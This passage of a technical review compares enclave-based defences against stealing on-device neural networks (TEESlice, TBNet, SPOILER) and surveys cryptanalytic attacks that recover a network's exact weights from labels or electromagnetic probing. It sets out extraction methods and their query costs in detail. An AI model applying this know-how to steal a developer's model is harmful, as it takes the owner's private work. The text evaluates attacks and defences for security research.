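Suppose the layer multiplies by 3, $p$ is 257, the activation is 7 and the mask is 200. The enclave sends 207 to the GPU, which returns 621. Dividing 621 by 257 leaves a remainder of 107. The enclave then subtracts 86, the remainder of 3 × 200, to get 21, which is 3 × 7. The enclave uses each mask only once, so the GPU can't learn anything about the 7 from 207.

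The mask doesn't prevent tampering, though. If an attacker adds 5 to the GPU's answer, the enclave ends up with the right answer plus 5, so the attacker could shift a slice's inputs without being able to read them. The enclave can catch this with Freivalds' algorithm. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, it picks a random vector $s$, calculates $Ws$ in advance, and checks that

$$g(h)^{\mathsf T} s = h^{\mathsf T}(Ws)$$

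The check takes far less work than recomputing the layer. Zhang and colleagues describe it as periodic, so an attacker might get some altered queries through.

Masking works only for linear operations, so the enclave also has to run the non-linear ones, such as ReLU. Language models are harder to protect this way because attention multiplies two sets of activations by each other:

$$(x_q + r_q)(x_k + r_k) = x_q x_k + x_q r_k + r_q x_k + r_q r_k$$

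The enclave can compute only the last term in advance. Computing the two middle terms would take as much work as the multiplication it is meant to offload. The extended paper, *TEESlice*, avoids this problem by replacing some attention modules, chosen during training, with a linear version.

eNNclave also exposes only public weights, but an attacker can read its boundary activations, whereas TEESlice encrypts them.

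### How closely labels reproduce a TEESlice network

The attacker has the same query budget as before and knows which public backbone the developer used and where the slices are. The table lists the fidelity of copies of TEESlice networks, then of copies of fully shielded networks.

| Original network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.8% / 24.8% | 9.5% / 11.7% | 23.5% / 16.0% | 53.5% / 49.4% |
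| ResNet18 | 31.7% / 20.2% | 11.2% / 15.5% | 29.3% / 21.5% | 53.5% / 46.6% |
| ResNet34 | 26.5% / 11.8% | 11.0% / 17.7% | 35.5% / 21.0% | 47.1% / 45.2% |
| VGG16 | 31.1% / 14.9% | 10.1% / 11.4% | 33.6% / 19.3% | 48.9% / 46.5% |
| VGG19 | 24.1% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 10.7% | 35.4% / 19.6% | 44.9% / 44.0% |
| Mean | 26.7% / 16.5% | 10.8% / 13.4% | 31.4% / 19.5% | 49.5% / 46.3% |

Copies of TEESlice networks had an average fidelity of 29.6%, compared with 87.6% for DarkneTZ under the same attack. Pictures designed to fool the victim succeeded 12.0% of the time on average when made with the TEESlice copies, compared with 99.7% for DarkneTZ. This is strong evidence that the attacker's earlier success came mostly from what was exposed and not from the labels. The results don't separate the effect of public weights from that of encrypted activations, because TEESlice uses both.

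The copies of TEESlice networks were closer than the fully shielded baseline in 15 of the 20 cases, and by about 6 points on average across all 20. Two other attacks suggest that this gap probably comes from chance in training or from differences between the networks being copied, rather than from a small leak. An attacker who ignored the slices and trained a copy with the original network's architecture reached 29.4% on average, and one who used only the public ResNet18 reached 31.2%. Neither needed anything from the device except labels and, in the second case, the name of the backbone.

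In these extra attacks on AlexNet and the two VGG networks, copies with the original architecture made the most successful fooling pictures in 11 of 12 cases. Zhang and colleagues explain that such pictures transfer more easily between networks of the same architecture. But the network that TEESlice puts on the device is built on ResNet18, so copies based on ResNet18 should have had that advantage. Perhaps the labels came from the original networks instead of the sliced ones, or perhaps AlexNet and VGG copies make better fooling pictures. If the labels did come from the original networks, the experiment is a weaker test of TEESlice. The argument from TEESlice's construction still holds, because the attacker sees only labels and masked numbers, apart from the backbone's identity and the layout of the slices.

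Zhang and colleagues also tested their design on a text model, BART, using three tasks with two possible answers each. Copies of the model protected by their design were 55.5% accurate on average, compared with 56.1% when the whole model was shielded and 81.5% when nothing was. On two of the tasks, copies of both protected versions scored within about 3 points of the 50% expected from random guessing.

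### What the slices cost

In the 12 main cases, the enclave did 4.95% of the computation on average, while DarkneTZ had to shield 82% to bring fidelity down to the baseline. Across all 20 cases, *TEESlice* reports an average of 3.44%, ranging from 0.27% for VGG19 to 12.48% for AlexNet. In their extended paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks need proportionally fewer slices. A simpler explanation is that the percentages are relative to the original network. ResNet34 does about twice as much arithmetic as ResNet18, and its share is about half as large, as one would expect if the slices hardly changed.

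The amount of arithmetic also predicts running time poorly here. On a desktop computer with SGX and a GPU, the slices took 40% of the running time, moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36%, the non-linear operations took 21%, and the backbone took 3%. TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for full shielding and 103 to 495 for no protection.

Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice is on average 18 times faster than full shielding. Part of that speed-up comes from switching to a faster network, because the TEESlice replacement for VGG16 runs on a ResNet18 backbone. A developer willing to use ResNet18 could instead run all of it in the enclave and process 7.7 pictures per second. The TEESlice networks are about 7.6 times faster than that on average.

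These speeds also exclude the preparation of masks. Every prediction uses up a mask for each linear layer, and $g(r)$ has to be calculated for each mask. If the enclave does this while the device is idle, it still does the backbone's linear arithmetic, so it saves little work over many queries. If the vendor does it, the device has to download the results. The paper's reviewers worried that heavy use would exhaust the supply, and Zhang and colleagues replied that the device could request more when less than about 5% remained. A vendor could also ration the masks, which would limit queries much as the counter suggested for eNNclave would, though Zhang and colleagues do not propose this.

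The average loss of accuracy is close to zero, but some networks lose several points. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% and ResNet34 from 81.0% to 76.5%. Five of the 20 networks ended up below the 99% limit that was supposed to stop the pruning. AlexNet gained 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 because its replacement has a stronger backbone. The developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy when the public network can't easily match the original.

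### Matching full shielding and resisting copying

A partly shielded network is as hard to copy as a fully shielded one if its exposed parts give an attacker no advantage over labels alone. Even then, it resists copying only if an attacker can't train a good copy from labels alone. TEESlice is designed to keep the exposed parts from helping an attacker, but it does not make the labels less informative.

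Zhang and colleagues tested the first property with larger query budgets. They copied CIFAR-100 networks using 12 budgets, from 50 to 30,000 labels, and compared TEESlice with full shielding at each. The accuracy of the copies did not differ significantly ($p = 0.81$), and the fidelity results were similar. This doesn't prove that the two defenses are equal, but copies based on the public backbone also did only 0.76% better against TEESlice than against full shielding. An attacker with many labels therefore seems to gain almost nothing from the exposed backbone.

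This comparison would give the same result whether both kinds of copy were useless or both were excellent. A budget of 30,000 labels is 60% as large as CIFAR-100's training set and far more than the few hundred used to get the low fidelity figures. Both Shi and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues made much better copies of fully shielded networks with still more labels.

Even a small label budget can be enough if the public model is good. In *SPOILER*, Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) attacked several designs with labels for 1% of the training data, or 500 labels for each CIFAR dataset and 1,000 for TinyImageNet. They used two older networks and ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image with attention. They reported accuracy, not fidelity. The "unprotected" column in the table gives the accuracy of the ordinary victim, and the other columns give the accuracy of the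 copies. Kang and colleagues re-implemented TBNet and the ViT-Base version of TEESlice themselves.

| Network and data | Unprotected | Fully shielded | TEESlice | TBNet | SPOILER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 31.7% | 14.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| VGG16, TinyImageNet | 62.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 57.6% | 57.9% | 40.2% | 12.4% |
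| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 79.6% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 61.3% | 14.4% | 15.5% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 93.3% | 94.0% | – | 10.0% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 92.6% | 32.0% | 32.1% | – | 1.4% |
| ViT-Base, TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 43.7% | 45.2% | – | 0.5% |

In another group's tests, TEESlice again matches full shielding almost exactly. But both protect ViT-Base poorly on CIFAR-10. The copy of the fully shielded network was 93.3% accurate and the original 98.6%, so the two must have given the same label to between 91.9% and 94.6% of test pictures. The attacker achieved this without reading any private weights. Presumably the public model already separated the ten classes so well that the attacker needed only a few labels to identify them.

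For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues' copy of a fully shielded network was 57.6% accurate, while Zhang and colleagues' was only 19.9% accurate with a similar budget. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from different training settings or different public weights. Exposed weights seem less decisive when compared with the stronger baseline, though still important. When Kang and colleagues tested DarkneTZ with the last three layers or blocks shielded, their copy was 32 points more accurate than their copy of the fully shielded network. In Zhang and colleagues' test, with only the last layer shielded, the advantage was 68 points.

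The copies of TBNet and SPOILER did worse than the fully shielded baseline. An attacker can always ignore the exposed weights and work from the labels alone, so a result far below the baseline usually means that the attacker chose a bad starting point, not that these designs protect a network better than hiding all of it.

### TBNet's two branches

Liu and colleagues split a network into two branches that run side by side. The developer uses the trained victim model as the exposed branch and creates a second branch with the same architecture in the enclave. At each layer, the exposed branch sends its activations to the enclave, which adds them to its own and passes the sum to its next layer without sending anything back to the exposed branch.

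The developer trains both branches together to minimise

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x, W_R, W_T),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum \big(|\gamma_R| + |\gamma_T|\big)$$

Here $W_R$ and $W_T$ are the weights of the exposed and hidden branches, $f$ is their joint output, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. $\gamma_R$ and $\gamma_T$ scale each channel in the normalisation layers, and the penalty pushes the less useful ones towards zero. After training, the developer adds the two scales for each channel, removes the 10% of channels with the smallest sums from both branches, and retrains. The developer repeats this until accuracy falls too far, then restores the exposed branch to its state before the last round of pruning, so that its shape doesn't reveal the hidden one's.

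Unlike TEESlice, TBNet leaves privately trained weights outside the enclave. It relies on training to move the information in those weights into the enclave, but nothing in the loss makes the exposed branch classify poorly on its own. For VGG18 on CIFAR-10, the exposed branch alone was 69.8% accurate, compared with 90.7% for both branches together. For ResNet20, it was 10.0% accurate, which is chance. But Liu and colleagues had left the skip connections out of the exposed ResNet branch, which could explain much of its low accuracy.

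Liu and colleagues gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the real training data to fine-tune the exposed branch, but did not try to copy a network from its labels. With all of the data, the VGG18 branch reached 65.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 68.4% for the protected network. They count this as successful protection, but the attacker came within 3 points, and anyone with the whole training set could train a good network without stealing one.

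In Kang and colleagues' label-only test, the TBNet copies were 17 to 36 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than copies of fully shielded networks. They started the TBNet copies from the exposed branch, which training and pruning had altered to work with the hidden branch. A clean public VGG16 or ResNet18 would probably have been a better starting point.

The design also saves little time. On a Raspberry Pi, it was at most 1.22 times faster than running the whole victim model in the enclave. Liu and colleagues also removed the exposed branch of the VGG18 network and retrained the hidden branch alone, which reached 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A developer could run just that smaller branch in the enclave, expose no weights, and lose about 3 points of accuracy compared with TBNet.

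### SPOILER's poisoned backbone

Kang and colleagues go further and train the exposed network to fail when used alone. Their system, SPOILER, adds a small network in the enclave to a public backbone on the GPU. An automated search chooses the small network's structure to suit the device's speed and secure memory. As in TBNet, activations travel only from the GPU into the enclave, so the two parts can work at the same time. SPOILER shrinks these activations to save time but does not encrypt them.

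The developer then trains both parts with the loss

$$L = \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(M_c(x), y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KD}\big(M_c(x), M_t(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(M_b(x), y)$$

$M_c$ is the combined network, $M_b$ is the exposed backbone alone, and $M_t$ is a teacher whose outputs the combined network learns to match. CE is the cross-entropy with the true labels, and KD is the distillation loss. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total loss by making the backbone's answers worse. The negative term has no lower limit, because the backbone can always give the right class a smaller probability. Kang and colleagues therefore keep $\lambda$ at 0.01 or below in the main tests and cap the size of each training step.

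The combined networks' accuracy was within half a percentage point of ordinary networks' on CIFAR-10, and the largest loss was 2.3 points, on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, the combined ResNet18 reached 68.7%, compared with 61.3% for the ordinary one, possibly because SPOILER's training includes a teacher. Raising $\lambda$ makes the exposed backbone less useful to a thief but also tends to make the combined network less accurate.

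In most cases, the attacker's copies were close to guessing. Kang and colleagues' attacker fine-tuned the poisoned backbone on the victim's labels, but their threat model also allows the attacker to identify and download the clean public version of that backbone. Starting from the clean version is essentially the attack on a fully shielded network, which produced a copy of ResNet18 that was 57.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.4% from the poisoned start. For ViT-Base, the figures were 93.3% and 10.0%. The labels would come from a SPOILER network instead of an ordinary one, but they should be about equally useful because the two networks are about equally accurate. Kang and colleagues do not report this attack on SPOILER itself.

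Their preliminary experiment also supports this. They exposed different shares of the weights of a network trained to give wrong answers, and the resulting copies were less accurate than those that started from a public pre-trained model. Poisoning can therefore make the exposed weights worthless to an attacker, but it can't take away the public weights the attacker already has, so SPOILER can at best match full shielding.

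A backbone's wrong answers may not show that it is protected, because the network can still contain the information needed to give the right ones. If a backbone always ranked the correct class last, it would be 0% accurate, but reversing the ranking would make it a perfect classifier. The attacker's low scores after fine-tuning are better evidence of protection. However, the ViT-Base copy scored exactly 10.0% on CIFAR-10, the same as a network that gives one answer for every picture. This suggests that its training broke down, perhaps because poisoning had left the weights in a state that ordinary training settings couldn't repair.

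A more careful attacker would leave the poisoned backbone unchanged, record the activations it sends to the enclave, and train only a small replacement for the hidden network. The activations must still be useful, since the real hidden network turns them into accurate answers. The attacker might even be able to ignore the backbone's last layers. In Kang and colleagues' test of VGG16 on CIFAR-100, SPOILER ran faster than the unprotected network because the hidden part could finish without waiting for the rest of the backbone. SPOILER was still 72.1% accurate, so activations from the earlier layers and a network small enough for the enclave were sufficient for that accuracy. Kang and colleagues did not try this attack, and how many labels it would need is unknown.

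## Recovering exact weights from labels alone

Most of the copies described so far were made by training a network until it roughly fit the labels. Cryptographers have developed a different method, which calculates the hidden weights from the points where the label changes. On small networks, this has produced copies that agree with the original on almost every input tested, even random noise. The method needs far more queries than training and works only under strict conditions.

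### How the decision boundary reveals the weights

The methods apply to networks with ReLU units. A unit is active when the sum of its weighted inputs is positive, and inactive when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these states, the whole network is a linear function of its input,

$$f(x) = \Gamma x + \beta$$

where $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on which units are active. Two classes tie where their logits are equal, so the decision boundary between them is flat until a unit switches. There it bends.

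An attacker who sees only labels can find these bends. They locate a point on the boundary by binary search, find more points nearby to measure the boundary's direction, and follow it in a straight line until the labels show that it has turned. At the bend, some unit's weighted sum is exactly zero.

Suppose a network has two inputs and one unit in its first layer computes $r(x_1 - 1)$, where $r$ is the ReLU function. The unit switches on or off along the line $x_1 = 1$. If the attacker finds bends in the decision boundary at (1, 0) and (1, 3), the line through them gives the unit's weights, (1, 0), and its bias, −1, up to a common factor. With more inputs, the line becomes a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. Two bends can still be enough for a first-layer unit, because the boundary's directions on either side of one bend give all but one of the surface's dimensions,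 and the second bend can give the last.

The attacker needs to know the sign of the common factor, because it determines on which side of the surface the unit is active. They don't need to know its size, because they can compensate for it in the next layer. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and signs, they can calculate its outputs for any input, treat those as the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the process.

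An image classifier's boundary has far too many flat pieces to map one by one. The attacker needs to map only some of them, because the bends between them come from a limited set of hidden units, and each unit can cause many bends. A network with 832 hidden units has only 832 sets of weights to find, however many pieces its boundary has.

Training leaves errors because many different networks fit the same labels, and chance affects which one training finds. An attacker can avoid this by solving equations for the weights instead. Each extra halving of the search interval doubles the precision of a boundary point, and the copy ends up with the victim's own weights, apart from rescaling. It should therefore behave like the victim even on inputs unlike any the attacker queried.

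### From four units to nearly a million weights

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that labels can be enough to make a functionally equivalent copy of a network, up to an overall scale. Earlier attacks of this kind needed the network's raw output, and several groups, including Jagielski and colleagues, had described label-only output as a defence against them. Chen, Dong and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the network computes with 64-bit precision. The network also needed a single output, which limited it to two classes.

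Their victims had up to 100,000 parameters (weights and biases), and the attack took a few hours on one processor core. But the networks had no more than four hidden units, so nearly all the weights must have connected the inputs to those few units. For $n$ hidden units in $k$ layers, the amount of computation grows roughly like

$$n \cdot 2^{\,n^2+n+k}$$

This is about 17 million for four units in two layers and $5 \times 10^{34}$ for ten units, so the method could not work on a network of practical size.

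Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025. They introduced the method of following the boundary to its bends, and a faster way to find the signs. To find a unit's sign, the attacker starts at a bend caused by that unit, follows the boundary in both directions, and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the unit is active, because an inactive unit passes nothing on. The attacker repeats this at many of the unit's bends and takes a majority vote.

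Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 832 hidden units in four layers, ten classes and 935,370 parameters. Chen and colleagues' method would have needed around $2^{256}$ steps to extract it. Carlini and colleagues state that the time and queries their method needs grow only polynomially with the number of units. They list a few exceptions, such as a unit that has no effect on the decision boundary, and expect these to be rare in normally trained networks.

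### Units that almost never switch

In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. The attack can find a unit's weights only if the attacker sees the unit switch between active and inactive. The copy can leave out a unit that is always inactive, because its output is zero. But a unit that is always active still affects the next layer, and a single one missing from the copy can stop the attack by making the attacker's calculations for later layers wrong.

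To see how common the problem is, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST. They fed in random inputs and recorded how often each unit was active. Among the most extreme units in each layer, the probability of switching fell exponentially with depth, approaching zero. In a search that found a million bends, each unit's share was roughly proportional to how often it switched, so a unit that switches a thousandth as often as another takes about a thousand times as many bends to find.

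This is good evidence that random search becomes impractical in deep networks. The attacker can need exponentially many queries to collect the bends used in the later calculations, even if those calculations take polynomial time. An attacker who chose inputs more cleverly might do better than random search, and Ito and colleagues did not show that every possible attack needs exponentially many queries.

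They also propose a remedy called cross-layer extraction. If a unit is always active, its ReLU does nothing, so the attacker can treat the unit as linear. The attacker then works out its weights together with those of the next layer, using the bends that the next layer's units cause. The copy gives the right labels as long as the unit stays active.

### Faster and complete attacks

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that Carlini and colleagues' sign test on trained networks used the victim's internal weights and states, which a real attacker can't see. A later version of the paper describes a complete attack from labels alone, but on an artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, with weights chosen in a way that made the signs much easier to find.

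Another problem was sorting the bends by the unit that caused them. Carlini and colleagues left this step out of their running time and estimated that a simple version would take weeks for a million bends. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use each bend to estimate the direction of the unit's weights, then group the bends whose estimates are nearly parallel. Sorting 2,000 bends this way took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

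An attack using only labels recovered the weights, up to sign, of the first two hidden layers of an MNIST network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. It also recovered 26 of the 64 units in the third layer. Recovering the second layer alone took about 1.8 billion queries.

Chen, Tang and colleagues also extended the attack to max pooling, a common operation in image networks that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The decision boundary usually bends where a unit switches on or off, but pooling can hide these bends, so the attacker can't rely on them. With about 2.1 billion queries, they recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, but not the fully connected layers after them. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses complete extraction from labels.

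Ito and colleagues' 2026 attack was the first to fully extract trained deep networks from labels alone. Their main advance is a way to find each unit's sign without further queries. A unit's weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary only when the unit is active, so across many bends, the boundary's alignment with those weights varies more on the active side. In a test on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, this method used 50 bends per unit and found the right sign for 506 of 510 units, while Carlini and colleagues' method found 337 from the same bends. Both methods had the exact weights of the earlier layers.

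Ito and colleagues ran the complete attack without such help on much smaller networks, with 784 inputs, ten classes and 16 units in each hidden layer. They measured how often the copy and the victim gave the same label on 100,000 random inputs.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
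| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

These copies match their victims on noise much more closely than trained copies do. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a Fashion-MNIST network, the copies agreed with it on at most 65.7% of random-pixel images. The networks and the type of noise were different, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Ito and colleagues did not report how often their copies agreed with the original networks on real images of digits or clothes. Agreement could be lower there because their attack missed four units in the six-layer networks. These units were active on at most 1% of random inputs, but they might be active more often on real images.

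The attack also needs a very large number of queries for such small networks. The four-layer networks have about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter. At 1,000 answers per second, collecting 5.3 billion labels would take two months, and collecting 106 billion would take more than three years.

### The missing final layer

Carlini and colleagues recovered every layer except the last, whose output units have no ReLU and so never switch or cause bends. In their CIFAR-10 network, that layer has only 650 of the 935,370 parameters, but the copy can't classify inputs without it. It is also the layer that a DarkneTZ-style design would hide.

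Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) point out this gap in the revised version of *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction*. Their own attack needs physical access to the device. They held an electromagnetic probe near a microcontroller and used the signal to tell whether each unit was active. This lets an attacker find each unit's switching surface without following the decision boundary. They recovered the hidden layers this way and trained only the last layer on labels.

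The copy's fidelity was 99.5% for a network with four hidden units and two classes. The 2024 attack by Chen, Dong and colleagues had copied the same type of network with 100% fidelity, though with about 41 times as many queries, so this result isn't evidence that the probe improves on labels alone. Fidelity was lower for larger or more complex networks, at 97.2% for one with the same architecture as the one Carlini and colleagues attacked, 93.2% for one with 1.7 million parameters, and 88.4% for a shortened MobileNet with only 5,234 parameters.

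These figures assume that the attacker always reads a unit's state correctly. In the physical test, a single reading was right 85.9% of the time. Coqueret and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over 13 readings would raise this to more than 99.9%, so a real attack would need many more measurements.

When Coqueret and colleagues gave the MobileNet copy the victim's real last layer, its fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%, so almost all of the disagreement came from training that one layer on labels. Zhang and colleagues' DarkneTZ copies of CIFAR-10 networks, which also lacked only the last layer, had an average fidelity of 89.5%. This is close to 88.4%, but Coqueret and colleagues queried with random inputs and had many more labels, so the match may be a coincidence.

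Coqueret and colleagues also trained a whole MobileNet copy on the queries from their attack. It agreed with the victim on 21.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, about twice the rate expected from guessing. They treat this as evidence that calculating weights works better than training, but the comparison is unfair to training. The queries were random inputs, which are poor training data. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' label-only copies reached 72.4% on the same dataset when they used ordinary photographs. The extraction attack also had the probe's readings, while the trained copy had only labels.

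### Calculating the final layer

An attacker can also calculate the last layer, because a point on the decision boundary gives an equation. Let $a$ be the activations entering the layer. Ordinary labels give only inequalities, but on the boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ the two logits are equal:

$$(w_c - w_j)\cdot a + (b_c - b_j) = 0$$

If the attacker knows $a$ at enough points on this boundary, they can solve for the difference between the two classes' weights and biases, up to a common factor. The differences among three classes must be consistent with one another, which fixes the ratios between their factors. If enough pairs of classes share a boundary, only one unknown scale remains for the whole layer, and it does not affect the labels.

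For ten classes and 512 features, this leaves 4,616 unknowns, so the attacker needs about that many boundary points. At 20 halvings per point, that would take around 92,000 labels, or 26 hours at one answer per second. An attacker with exact probabilities would need 513 queries. In practice, a label-only attacker could need more boundary points to offset small errors in them.

In *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025) used boundary points to recover the output layer and tested their methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. According to Coqueret and colleagues, the equations don't always have a unique solution, so the method sets some of the unknowns to fixed values. The recovered weights may then differ from the victim's, but the copies still had perfect fidelity.

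The September 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues also recovers the output layer, at least for small networks. They count all ten output units as recovered with no extra queries, and their copies match the original networks on at least 98% of inputs, which would be impossible without a good output layer. However, they don't describe a separate procedure for that layer, and they report the precision of the recovered weights only for the hidden layers.

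One of their results suggests that the output layer may not have been recovered exactly. In the four-layer MNIST network, the attack recovered all 64 hidden units with almost perfect weights, but the copy still disagreed with the victim on 1.5% of inputs, more than any of the other three copies. Missing units can't explain this, so the error was probably in the biases or the output layer.

### What applies to a shielded final block

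These attacks normally have to recover the early layers before the later ones. On a partly shielded network, the attacker can read the exposed layers and the boundary activations. If only a final linear layer is hidden, they don't need to find bends in the decision boundary. They can blend two pictures until the label changes, calculate the activations for that blend, and write an equation that sets the two labels' scores equal. Designs such as TEESlice prevent this by encrypting the activations.

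If the hidden block has several ReLU layers, the attacker can look for bends and treat the boundary activations as the inputs. A shallow block avoids much of the difficulty that Ito and colleagues found in 20-layer networks, and errors build up over fewer layers. In Coqueret and colleagues' MobileNet copy, which used 32-bit numbers, the largest weight error grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer.

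Size is a bigger obstacle. The networks in Ito and colleagues' complete attack had at most about 14,100 parameters, while the private head in eNNclave's indoor-scene example has about 5 million. Carlini and colleagues' result suggests the calculations could scale to wide layers, but the number of queries might still be impractical.

The method of finding bends doesn't directly apply to the last decoder layer of a language model such as Llama 2. The layer's units use a smooth activation function, so the decision boundary curves gradually instead of bending where a unit switches. The layer also contains attention, which multiplies activations by each other and so isn't piecewise linear.

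The attacks also assume precise arithmetic and unrestricted inputs. An attacker who runs the exposed layers can feed them unrounded numbers that no camera would produce, but can obtain only activations that those layers can output. Writing directly into the shared buffer would remove that limit, unless the enclave rejected unusual values. The enclave could also round the activations it receives, which would make each boundary point less precise. None of these groups tested their attack on a network with a shielded final layer, so the estimate of 92,000 labels for a ten-class layer remains a calculation.
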